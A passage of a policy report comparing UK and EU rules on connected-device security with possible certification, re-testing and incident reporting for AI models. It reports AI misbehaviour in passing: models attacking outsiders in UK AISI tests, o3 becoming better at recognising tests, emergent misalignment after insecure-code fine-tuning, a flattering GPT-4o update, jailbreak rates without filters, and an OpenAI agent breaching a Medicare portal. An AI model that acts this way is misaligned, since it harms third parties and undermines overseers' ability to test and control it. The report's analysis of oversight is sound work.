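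Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues ran a stronger test in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. They recruited 180 people online and designed the payments to give participants a financial reason to reveal what a device was worth to them. Participants would pay significantly more for better security and privacy. The largest premium was for storing data in the cloud without anything that identified the user. The smallest was for replacing a simple password login with multi-factor authentication, mainly because people found the extra step a nuisance.

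That last result is awkward for security labels, since multi-factor authentication protects an account very well. An earlier survey of 1,371 people by some of the same researchers similarly found that people generally recognised which label entries meant more risk, but sometimes still preferred the riskier device because it seemed easier to use.

Research by OPSS, the UK product regulator, found that people buying from online marketplaces rely on reviews more than on safety marks. Reviewers can report that a camera has a sharp picture and arrived on time, but they usually don't know whether its passwords follow a pattern, so an insecure camera can still collect thousands of five-star reviews.

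These findings are compatible because participants in an experiment see the label next to the price and are asked to choose, while marketplace shoppers see dozens of photographs, discounts and ratings, and may not see the label until the box arrives after they have paid. The label would probably influence more buyers if marketplaces had to display it beside the price. Singapore's 800 labelled products show that manufacturers will apply, but not whether the label led anyone to buy a different camera. Finding that out would require sales figures for similar products with and without the label.

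Labels can also work when shoppers don't use them. A retailer might refuse to stock unlabelled cameras, or a housing association might buy only locks with a high rating. Large buyers like these have the resources to learn what the levels mean.

### System cards as declarations

AI developers' closest equivalent to a statement of compliance is the system card, which reports how a company tested a model. Large developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to assess and limit serious risks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also publish certain information with each new model, and may do so in a system card.

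| | UK statement of compliance | System card | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A named person, for the manufacturer | Usually nobody by name | Usually nobody by name |
| What the company claims | The product meets a fixed list of requirements, in its opinion | Certain tests gave certain results | The company will manage risk in a certain way |
| Evidence | None | Often extensive, but the developer selects it | Mostly descriptions of procedures |
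| If the claim is false | The regulator can act under the PSTI regime | In California, the state can seek a penalty for materially false claims about catastrophic risk | The same, and also for not following the framework |

A system card usually gives outsiders far more information than a statement of compliance, but often commits the company to less. Schneider's statement gives little detail, but in it the company declares compliance with a list of requirements it didn't write. A developer can publish a system card of hundreds of pages without claiming that the model meets any outside requirement, mostly because few such requirements exist. The developer also decides which tests to include and how to describe a disappointing result.

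California's rule on false statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is stricter than the UK's wording about the manufacturer's opinion, because an honest belief must also be reasonable. But it will be difficult to prove that a developer's judgement about an uncertain risk was unreasonable, especially if experts disagreed at the time.

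A law could combine the strengths of both documents by requiring a signed statement of a page or two at the front of each system card. Most of Schedule 4 could be adapted easily. The developer would identify the exact weights and settings it tested instead of a product type and batch, and the version of each test instead of the edition of a device standard. The support period could become the minimum time for which the developer will monitor the model and fix serious flaws.

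The statement of compliance should separate facts from judgements. A regulator with access to the records can check a factual claim such as "We tested whether this version, with its safeguards off, would help with biological weapons." "The remaining risk is acceptable" is a judgement and needs reasons. If one general declaration covers both, readers could trust the judgement because the factual claim is sound.

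Requiring a named senior executive to sign would also help. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to personally certify the companies' financial reports. An executive who has to sign will usually ask the staff for proof first. But lawyers may cut candid passages from the system card to protect the person signing. The law could reduce this risk by protecting companies that disclose bad results and treating a serious omission as a false statement.

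It would also be unclear again what "accompany" means, because a person using a bank's chatbot may never visit the website of the company that made the model. The developer could send the statement to the bank along with access to the model, and the bank could link to it from the chat window. Few customers would click the link, but a journalist or regulator looking into a complaint would know where to start.

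### Whether an AI label could inform anyone

A shopper comparing cameras has some personal reason to care about security. But people choose AI models mainly for capability, speed and price, and much of the danger from the most capable models falls on people other than the buyer.

The experiments on device labels give little reason to expect that buyers will pay to protect strangers. Participants paid most to keep their own data private, and the experiments did not test whether they would pay extra for a camera that could not be used in an attack on a company like Dyn.

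A label on resistance to misuse could help criminals, because a low rating would help them find a model that will write malware. Detailed ratings of this kind are better suited to a regulator than to a public website, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness.

An AI label could still be useful for risks to the buyer. It could show how long the company keeps conversations, whether it trains on them, how often the model invents facts on a standard test, and, for parents, whether the chatbot has protections for children. Buyers can't easily discover these things by trying the product. But a good score on them wouldn't show whether the model could help build a weapon, so a single overall "safe AI" mark would mislead people badly.

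Business customers are a more promising audience, because a hospital or bank may have to pay for harm that its chatbot causes. The signed statement would probably be more useful to them than a symbol, because they have staff who can read it and they can write its claims into a contract. They also have only a few leading developers to compare, so they don't need star ratings to narrow down hundreds of products.

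## Keeping an assessment valid when the product changes

A statement of compliance or a label describes a product as it was on a particular date. A camera changes whenever its manufacturer updates the software, and a hosted AI model may change every few weeks. The UK and the EU treat updates to devices differently.

### A promise of updates without a second check

The UK's main rule about change requires manufacturers to publish a defined support period for security updates. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* Regulations define a security update as software that protects or improves a product's security, including fixes for flaws that the manufacturer finds or that someone reports to it. A manufacturer that extends the support period must publish the new end date as soon as it can.

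The manufacturer promises only how long it will provide updates. The Regulations don't specify how many it must issue or how quickly it must fix a flaw. They also set no minimum period, so a company could lawfully promise a single month.

The manufacturer doesn't have to assess a camera again after an update. An update that added a remote login with the same password on every unit would probably break the password rule, but nobody has to check for this before the update goes out, and the company doesn't have to sign a new statement of compliance for cameras already in people's homes.

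The expiry date on a Japanese or Singaporean label limits how old an assessment can get, but it doesn't depend on how much the product has changed. A manufacturer could rewrite most of a camera's software a week after getting the label and still rely on the label in the UK.

### When an update makes a new product

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter about both support and re-assessment. It requires a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. A manufacturer may set a shorter period only if people will use the product for less than five years, as with a contact-tracing app during a pandemic. Routers and operating systems usually need longer. The manufacturer must record how it chose the period, and the Commission can set a minimum for a type of product if manufacturers' choices seem inadequate.

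The Act also requires a manufacturer to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that affects whether the product meets the Act's security requirements for products, or that alters the intended purpose covered by the original assessment. The law then treats the product as new, and an outside body must be involved in the assessment if the product's class requires one. The table applies the Act's explanations to a home camera.

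| Update | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fix for a known flaw that also slows down logins | No | Its only purpose is to reduce the security risk |
| New icons or another menu language | Generally not | The camera's function and risk stay the same |
| A feature that lets other companies' apps control the camera | Probably | Attackers get a new way in |
| The same feature, if the manufacturer covered it in its first risk assessment | Perhaps not | The manufacturer foresaw the change, though an increase in risk could still count |

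A manufacturer can't avoid the rule by combining a new feature with a security fix. The Act also requires manufacturers to issue security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible, so that owners can install the fix without the feature.

Manufacturers feared that every bug fix would restart the five-year support period, according to *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. The Commission replied in guidance on 27 July 2026 that minor updates don't automatically restart it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of that guidance, explains that even a substantial modification only requires the manufacturer to reconsider the period. The manufacturer also doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change didn't affect. If another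 company makes the substantial modification, that company legally becomes the manufacturer.

### Why updates to AI models don't fit

Both laws assume that an ordinary update repairs a product whose function stays the same. The UK Regulations make no separate provision for updates that do more, while the Cyber Resilience Act treats them as exceptions that may need a new assessment. That assumption is fair for a camera, which does the same job after many updates. But AI developers often update models to make them do more, so the updates that the Act treats as exceptions are normal for AI.

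The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover most hosted models, because software that runs remotely usually falls outside it, according to Orrick. An app that a customer installs could bring the developer's servers into scope, though, since the Act covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work. Legislators might still borrow the Act's test of whether an update is substantial for AI, but the results would be odd. The intended purpose of a general-purpose assistant hardly ever changes, because the assistant was already meant to help with almost anything. Almost no update would therefore be substantial under a test based on purpose, but almost every update might be under one based on risk, because any improvement in coding or chemistry could help a criminal.

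Repairs to a model are also hard to separate from other changes. Engineers can fix a camera's login code without touching its video code, but retraining a model to correct one fault changes numbers that the model also uses for other tasks. For example, when researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to take fewer covert actions, it also became better at recognising tests. A customer can't accept one of those changes without the other.

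### What changes in a deployed model

A cryptographic fingerprint shows whether a model's weights have changed, but not whether anything around them has.

| What changes | Who usually changes it | Would the fingerprint reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, through further training | Yes |
| System instructions, the standing text that guides the model's behaviour | The developer, and companies that build products on the model | No |
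| Safeguards, such as filters | The developer, sometimes at a customer's request | No |
| Tools, such as web search | The developer, business customers and users | No |
| The software around the model, which gives it files and carries out its commands | The developer and business customers | No |
| Computing effort per answer | The developer, or a user who selects a higher setting | No |
| Fine-tuning | Customers | Only if the assessor can also examine the customer's version |

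Each of these can change what an assessor measured. New weights can make a model safer or more dangerous. In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Mythos 5.1 tried to attack outsiders far less often than Mythos 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than GPT-5.5. Both updates were numbered as minor releases. Developers can also miss such shifts. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in the company's tests, but none of them measured flattery.

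Instructions can greatly change a model's behavior without any retraining. When UK AISI recreated the July 2026 incident, an order not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in most runs. A change in instructions can also make behavior worse. In July 2025, xAI traced antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok to a change in the code around the model that had brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours.

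Removing a model's filters can undo most of its protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded against an unfiltered model, compared with 4.4% when filters checked its inputs and outputs. A developer that loosens its filters because customers complain about refusals may need a new safeguard test, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

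The next three kinds of change, to tools, surrounding software and computing power, can make the same weights more capable. xAI reported in 2025 that its Grok 4 model correctly answered about 25% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and about 39% when it could use tools. In *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of a set of real programming problems when it received some relevant files and had to answer in one go, and 12.5% with software that let it open files, edit them and run tests. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. These tests measured general problem-solving, but the same methods can help a model break into a network.

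Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behavior on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model almost never did. An assessor who re-tested only the model's coding would have missed these answers.

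These changes can also interact, and no assessor could test every combination. Ten features that can each be on or off give 1,024 configurations of a single set of weights.

### The one-third compute rule

EU guidelines on general-purpose AI treat changes by the original developer differently from changes by other companies. The European Commission (2025) considers a model's life to begin at the start of its main training run, and counts everything the developer does to it afterwards as part of the same model. If another company changes the model using more than a third of the original training compute, that company becomes the provider of a modified model and has its own legal duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that this threshold never applies to the original developer.

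If the original training used C operations and the modification uses M, the rule is

M > C ÷ 3

For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the line is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Suppose this model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and its developer trained it on about 8.3 trillion tokens, which gives 10²⁵ operations by the 6 × N × D rule of thumb. A customer then fine-tunes it once on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in all:

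6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁶) = 3.6 × 10¹⁸

The sizes are invented, but the number of examples matches the experiment by Betley and colleagues. The customer has used about a millionth of the computing power needed to reach the threshold, and would have to train the model on about 2.8 trillion tokens to cross it. A fine-tune that seriously changed the model's behaviour could therefore easily fall outside the rule.

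The European Commission meant to exempt most fine-tuning from a provider's duties. Its *General FAQ* says the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. This is a sensible way to spare a small firm that adapts a model to answer questions about its products. But the rule was designed to decide who has a provider's duties, and it would be a poor way to decide when a model needs testing again.

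The underlying legal question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to another law firm's briefing, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Compute is only an indicator of such a change, so the Commission might in principle pursue a dangerous modification that used little of it. The guidelines are also not legally binding. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes further Commission answers under which duties may also depend on who controls the resulting system. Control is useful to consider because a bank that writes its chatbot's instructions can answer for them, however little compute it used.

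If a company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, and that model poses systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations. Oddly, this is much lower than the usual threshold for the largest models. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a company that knows this has a threshold of 10²⁶, while one that can't find out has a threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴, thirty times lower. The 10²⁵ figure may also change soon. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

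How the law treats the original developer matters more for certification, because all the developer's later versions of a model count as the same model. A certificate for "the model" in this legal sense would therefore cover versions that nobody had tested. The developer must keep its documents up to date and, for models with systemic risk, assess the risks continuously. But an assessor could certify only the version and settings it had tested.

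### Updating the model report

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a rule on re-testing. A developer that signs its safety chapter gives the AI Office a "model report" on each covered model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has good reason to think something has seriously weakened that explanation. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing per answer, serious incidents, and evidence that earlier tests were unreliable. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change in the EU. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed.

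These triggers depend on what a change does, so they can cover a change that uses too little compute to meet the one-third rule. But the developer decides whether a change is serious enough to require an update, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the updated report before the release. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users shows why this is difficult, since a developer whose own tests look good may sincerely see no reason to update the report.

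### When testing takes longer than the release cycle

Suppose a developer releases a new version every four weeks. An assessor starts testing each version on the day of its release, needs six weeks to finish, and has enough staff to test several versions at once.

| Version | Release | Replacement | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Week 0 | Week 4 | Week 6 |
| 2 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 10 |
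| 3 | Week 8 | Week 12 | Week 14 |

Each certificate arrives two weeks after the developer has replaced the version it describes, so the current version is never certified. If the assessor has only one team, and that team always starts on the current version, it also skips one version in three.

More generally, if releases are R weeks apart and an assessment takes A weeks, the current version has a certificate for this share of the time, as long as A is less than R:

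(R − A) ÷ R

Cutting the assessment to one week would give a share of 75%. Customers would still use each new version for a week before anyone certified it, which could matter a great deal if the model had acquired a dangerous ability.

The developer could instead hold back each version until its assessment is finished. It could still release a version every four weeks if the assessor could work on two at a time, but each would reach customers six weeks later. That delay would put the developer at a disadvantage if its competitors didn't wait. It would also hold up fixes, so urgent ones would need a faster route.

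### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law lets a company get approval for future changes along with the original product. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) this power in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. In a "predetermined change control plan", the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

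Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, provided the new version finds at least as many strokes on a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms. The company can release a retrained version under the plan only if it passes this test, and hospitals then get the improvement without waiting for another review.

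Similarly, under the EU AI Act, if a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes that its provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

The approach works because the stroke software has one task and a measurable standard of success. A frontier developer often can't predict what a new round of training will enable its model to do, and experts haven't agreed on pass marks for many dangerous abilities. A plan that allowed "general improvements" would permit almost any change. Using the same test images for every update also lets a company tune its software to those images.

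Advance plans could still work for some routine changes to AI models, such as blocking a new kind of jailbreak or moving a model to different chips. The developer would agree on the tests beforehand and seek a new review if the results fell outside set limits.

### Re-testing in proportion to the change

A scheme could also require more testing for bigger changes. The table gives one possible arrangement.

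| Change | Check before release |
|---|---|
| A stricter filter or a small repair to the surrounding software | The developer runs a short standard set of tests and records the change |
| A new tool, a looser filter or much more computing effort per answer | An outside assessor repeats the tests that the change could affect |
| Further training of existing weights | The assessor repeats the main capability, safeguard and conduct tests |
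| A new large training run, or a surprising result after a smaller change | A full assessment |

Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidance on that Act, describes a similar way to save work. A new assessment focuses on the modified parts of a product but considers their effect on the whole. Engineers can often show from a camera's code that an update to the video player doesn't affect the passwords. Nobody can yet do the same for a retrained neural network. The fine-tune on insecure code affected answers about unrelated subjects, so every change to the weights needs at least some tests that seem unrelated to it.

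Someone also has to choose the level of testing, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to describe a big change as a small one. A regulator could reduce this problem by listing examples for each level and checking a sample of past decisions.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of twelve monthly updates raises a model's success rate on a dangerous task by 5% of its previous value. No single update looks important, but after a year the rate is about 80% higher (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). Testers should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one that had a full assessment.

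### Monitoring the model in use

Continuous monitoring doesn't require anyone to predict which changes matter. An assessor can run the same kinds of tests on a hosted model every day and look for changes in the results, much as Lempesis and colleagues' 5G system monitors devices on a network. The developer can also search its own records for signs of misuse. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to test products regularly throughout the support period and, according to Orrick, to review whether new threats require different tests.

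The main weakness is that monitoring finds a problem only after it has reached users. Rare failures can take days to appear. Suppose an update makes a model misbehave in 0.3% of tasks, and an assessor runs 100 test tasks a day. The chance of seeing at least one failure on the first day is

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

After ten days it is about 95%, and by then a popular model may have done millions of real tasks. The estimate is also optimistic, because a model that recognises the tests may behave better in them.

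Even developers, who can see far more than an outside assessor, sometimes miss changes in their own products. In August 2025 a fault at Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents, which made some answers worse. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, about a month after the fault began, and acknowledged that its usual tests had not picked up the problems users were reporting. Developers also can't monitor copies of an open-weight model that run on other people's computers.

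### Certifying the developer's process

A certifier could assess how the developer makes and releases models instead of reassessing each version. It would check, for example, who can approve a change, whether staff run the required tests, and whether anyone can stop a release when the results are bad. The certificate could then remain valid through dozens of updates. Because there are only a few frontier developers, an assessor could also study each one in much more depth than would be practical with hundreds of camera makers.

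The FDA tried something similar for medical software in a pilot between 2017 and 2022. The agency worked with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, on a plan to judge a company's quality and record first and then review its products more lightly. It concluded that it would need new legal powers to do this, so the pilot offers little evidence about whether this kind of oversight keeps products safe.

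A sound process can still produce a dangerous model. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Eighteen months later, its Mythos 5 model attacked real people and organisations during UK AISI's test. The certificate didn't guarantee that any particular model would behave well, so the incident doesn't prove the auditors wrong. But a customer could easily have taken the certificate as such a guarantee. Inspectors can also fail to notice that a company isn't following its own procedures, as TÜV Rheinland did with the breast implants.

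Process certification is most useful for deciding how much freedom a developer gets to make small changes. A company with a good record could run the standard tests itself and release minor updates under a plan set in advance. If an inspector found that it had skipped tests or labelled a major change as minor, it would need an outside assessment before every update. New weights from a large training run should get a full assessment whatever the company's record, because a good process can't show what a new model can do.

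## Finding failures after release and enforcing the rules

The PSTI regime requires no outside test before or after a camera goes on sale, so it depends on someone noticing failures later and on the regulator, OPSS, making companies fix them.

### What a company must do when its product fails

Suppose a researcher tells a manufacturer that all its cameras ship with the default password "admin". Under the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*, the manufacturer must take all reasonable steps to find out whether this is true. If it is, the manufacturer must try, as soon as practicable, to fix the fault and keep unsold cameras from reaching customers. It must also notify OPSS, the importers and distributors it supplied, and any other manufacturer of the camera that it knows of. The notice must describe the failure, the known risks and whether any fix has worked. The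 manufacturer must keep a record of the investigation for ten years, even if it found nothing wrong.

A manufacturer can't avoid the duty to fix the fault by ignoring its email, because that duty also applies if it "ought to be aware" of a failure. But the Act requires any notice to be given "as soon as possible" rather than by a fixed deadline, which leaves room to argue about whether three weeks was too long. The Act also lets ministers decide when a manufacturer must tell its customers, but the 2023 Regulations don't specify any such case, so the cameras' owners may first hear about the password from a newspaper.

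These duties apply only when a company has broken one of the security requirements. If the researcher had instead found a flaw that let strangers watch the video, the Act would not require a manufacturer that had met those requirements to fix the flaw or tell OPSS.

### What the regulator can do

The table summarises the powers described in OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024), the regulator's guidance on enforcement.

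| Power | When OPSS can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance notice | It has reasonable grounds to believe that a company has broken a duty | The company must put things right by a deadline, and may have to prove that it has |
| Stop notice | It has reasonable grounds to believe that a company is breaking a duty or is likely to | The company must stop supplying the product, or meet certain conditions first |
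| Recall notice | Customers already have the product, the company is doing too little, and the milder powers would not be enough | The company must arrange for customers to return the product |
| Fine | It is satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that a company has broken a duty | The company pays without a criminal trial |
| Forfeiture order | A court agrees | The company hands over the products, and the court may allow their destruction |

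A company normally has ten days to respond before OPSS issues a notice, and 28 days before it imposes a fine. In urgent cases, OPSS can issue a stop or recall notice immediately. Disobeying a notice is a criminal offence. If a company disobeys a recall notice, OPSS can also carry out the recall and charge the company for it.

The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue below £250 million, the maximum is therefore £10 million, even if it sells only £2 million of cameras a year. OPSS can add up to £20,000 for each day that the breach continues after the payment deadline. When it sets the amount, it considers the harm, how far the company was to blame, and whether the company disclosed the problem promptly and fully. The money goes into the government's general account, so OPSS gains no money by fining more companies.

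A company can appeal to a tribunal within 28 days, and the appeal suspends the notice until the tribunal decides. A manufacturer could therefore keep selling its camera while it appeals against a stop notice, although it would still be breaking the underlying rule if OPSS was right. If there was no breach and the company was not at fault, OPSS may have to compensate it for its losses.

These protections are reasonable for cameras. But if an AI model were helping criminals attack hospitals, a delay of several months would defeat the purpose of a stop notice. An AI law should keep an urgent stop order in force during an appeal, with a hearing within days and compensation if the regulator was wrong.

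### The first two years of enforcement

OPSS publishes its formal enforcement actions in half-yearly lists. The lists for April 2024 to March 2026 cover the first 23 months of the PSTI regime and contain no action under it. OPSS's policy is to publish every notice and fine, so it probably issued none under the regime in that period, although it sometimes adds entries later.

The regulator, OPSS, enforced rules on other kinds of products. In October 2025 it banned the supply of a network cable and ordered a recall, after buying and testing the cable and finding that its fire rating was worse than declared. In May 2025 OPSS stopped a company from supplying safety glass without a proper declaration. It lifted the ban four days later, when the company had produced the documents and was carrying out the required factory tests. When a stove maker did not respond to compliance notices about missing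 documents, OPSS followed up two months later with stop notices covering ten models. OPSS could use similar methods against a camera whose statement of compliance is missing or false.

The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) has so far preferred to give advice on connectable products. Its *Delivery Report 2025/26* describes a year of explaining the rules to businesses and gathering evidence for future enforcement. Staff completed more than 100 product assessments and checked more than 200 vulnerability disclosure policies. They also bought products such as smart locks, plugs and thermostats to check. When they found a problem, they asked the company to correct it.

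Starting gently is defensible, since many companies were unsure which products the law covered. But OPSS has not published how many of the products failed, although it gives such figures for other work in the same report. For example, none of the 28 makers of heat-soaked safety glass that it inspected could initially provide a compliant declaration, and it found 340 faults in a check of 3,474 fuel labels. The statistical annex for the previous year (OPSS, 2025) has no compliance figures for connectable products either. Without a failure rate, nobody outside the regulator can judge whether advice is enough.

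One hundred assessments is also few for this market. DSIT's contractors mapped 1,024 products. If those were the whole market and OPSS never assessed the same product twice, each product would have had about a one-in-ten chance of being assessed that year. The true chance is lower, because the contractors' count missed many products on online marketplaces.

OPSS has tested electric vehicle charge points, which have their own regulations, much more thoroughly. It tested 15 models against every safety, security and functional requirement it thought it could assess, and recorded 70 results for each model, or 1,050 in all. It has not published a pass rate. Under the PSTI regime, OPSS has only three security requirements to check on a camera, which limits how much it can learn.

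### How many manufacturers comply

Shortly before the rules took effect, DSIT's contractors asked manufacturers whether all their products already met each requirement. Of the 33 that answered, 52% said yes for passwords, 58% for reporting security problems and 27% for support periods. At least 85% thought they were likely to meet each requirement by the deadline. These answers probably overstate compliance across the industry, since only 33 of 394 manufacturers took part.

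The contractors also checked public information about 70 companies and found evidence that 24 of them, about a third, met the reporting requirement, compared with 58% in the survey. For 34 companies, the contractors could not tell whether a support period had been published. Shoppers probably couldn't find out when updates for those companies' products end either.

The best long-term evidence covers only the reporting requirement. Since 2018 the consultancy Copper Horse has checked each year whether popular makers of connected products around the world give researchers a way to report security flaws. The latest figures are in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, January 2026).

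| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

The share of manufacturers with a reporting channel fell in 2023, when Copper Horse greatly enlarged its sample. By 2025 the sample had 491 manufacturers, of which 199 had a channel. Newly added manufacturers lower the average. Only 16 of the 68 added in 2025 (24%) had a channel, compared with 183 of the other 423 (43%).

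Only 136 of the 491 manufacturers, or 28%, had a policy and gave some indication of when they would reply, as UK law requires. The rest were not necessarily breaking UK law, because the sample is global and some may not sell in Britain.

The law probably explains part of the improvement. The share of manufacturers with both a policy and a timetable more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, when the rules began, and some of the new policies cite the UK law. But the share with any reporting channel was already rising by about four percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022. It rose by about five points between 2024 and 2025, when manufacturers were also preparing for new rules in the EU and Australia. Customers can also create pressure without a law. Among 48 makers of business devices that Copper Horse tracks separately, 44 had a policy, although the UK rules are aimed at consumer products.

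Copper Horse also looks at the makers of popular connected products sold at large retailers. The share of these makers with a reporting channel rose in all three regions it checked.

| Retailers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% |
| Continental Europe | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 45% | 78% |

The retail figures can't show how much the UK law achieved. If the law were the main cause, the biggest rise should have been in Britain. The researchers checked 29 manufacturers at Walmart in 2024 but only 15 in 2025, which explains part of the American rise. Without Walmart, the American figure still rose from 60% to 80%. However, Britain started higher and had less room to improve, and a manufacturer that writes a policy for Britain will usually put it on a website that Americans can read too.

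Some companies may have avoided setting up a reporting channel because they misunderstood it. The IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (2024) explains that a disclosure policy does not require a company to publish flaws it has not yet fixed. Other companies set up a channel and then neglected it. Panesar and colleagues found that Tefal's product manuals gave a web address for its policy that no longer worked, so a regulator that checks a policy once can't assume it will still be there a year later.

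### Online marketplaces

In 2025, Panesar and colleagues found that every popular manufacturer they checked at the British retailers Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a reporting channel, but only nine of the 15 they checked on Amazon UK did. This matters because DSIT's contractors found that 88% of brands were for sale on other companies' online marketplaces, compared with 45% in other companies' physical shops.

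A shop that buys and resells cameras has a distributor's duties, but a marketplace that only hosts another seller's listing may have none. If that seller posts each camera from abroad, there may be no British importer either. Sometimes nobody can identify the manufacturer. On Walmart's website, Copper Horse's researchers found a GPS vehicle tracker with no brand name and a connected product from Teewix, a brand that seemed to sell trousers. The regulator can't fine a manufacturer 4% of its worldwide revenue if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is.

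Online marketplaces can remove a product from sale when its seller won't act. Between April and September 2024, OPSS issued 18 recall notices for life jackets, climbing harnesses and similar equipment sold online, all but one to sellers in China. OPSS would have struggled to make a small Chinese seller recall a product, but the marketplace removed the listing in every case. This stops new sales, though it doesn't retrieve products that people have already bought, and a seller may return under another name.

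The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers give marketplaces duties of their own, and the government began consulting on product safety reforms in March 2026. These reforms are mainly about products that could injure someone, so ministers may need to state that the new duties also apply to insecure cameras.

An AI law would face the same problem on websites where anyone can upload an altered open-weight model. The uploader may be anonymous and abroad, but the website is easier to find and can at least remove the file.

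### Deadlines for reporting flaws and incidents

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report some dangerous flaws to the authorities, even if they have not broken a rule. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, with a final report due a month after the notification. Manufacturers send the reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and must also inform affected users.

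Separate deadlines make sense because a company may know little on the first day except that an attack is under way, though that can be enough for the authorities to warn others. Manufacturers don't have to report flaws that nobody is known to be exploiting, which limits how many secret, unfixed flaws a thief could learn about by stealing the authorities' records.

AI laws have started to set similar deadlines.

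| Law | What the company must report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK PSTI regime | A breach of the security requirements | As soon as possible | The greater of £10 million and 4% of worldwide revenue |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | 24 hours for the early warning | The greater of €15 million and 2.5% of worldwide revenue |
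| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; the voluntary code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The greater of €15 million and 3% of worldwide revenue |

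The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. California's law covers four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

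A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many failures a regulator would want to know about are much smaller.

Britain has no comparable duty for AI developers, an absence that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists as Gap VI. Gap VII concerns powers to stop a model, and Gap VIII concerns irreversible releases.

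### The Medicare breach as a test case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

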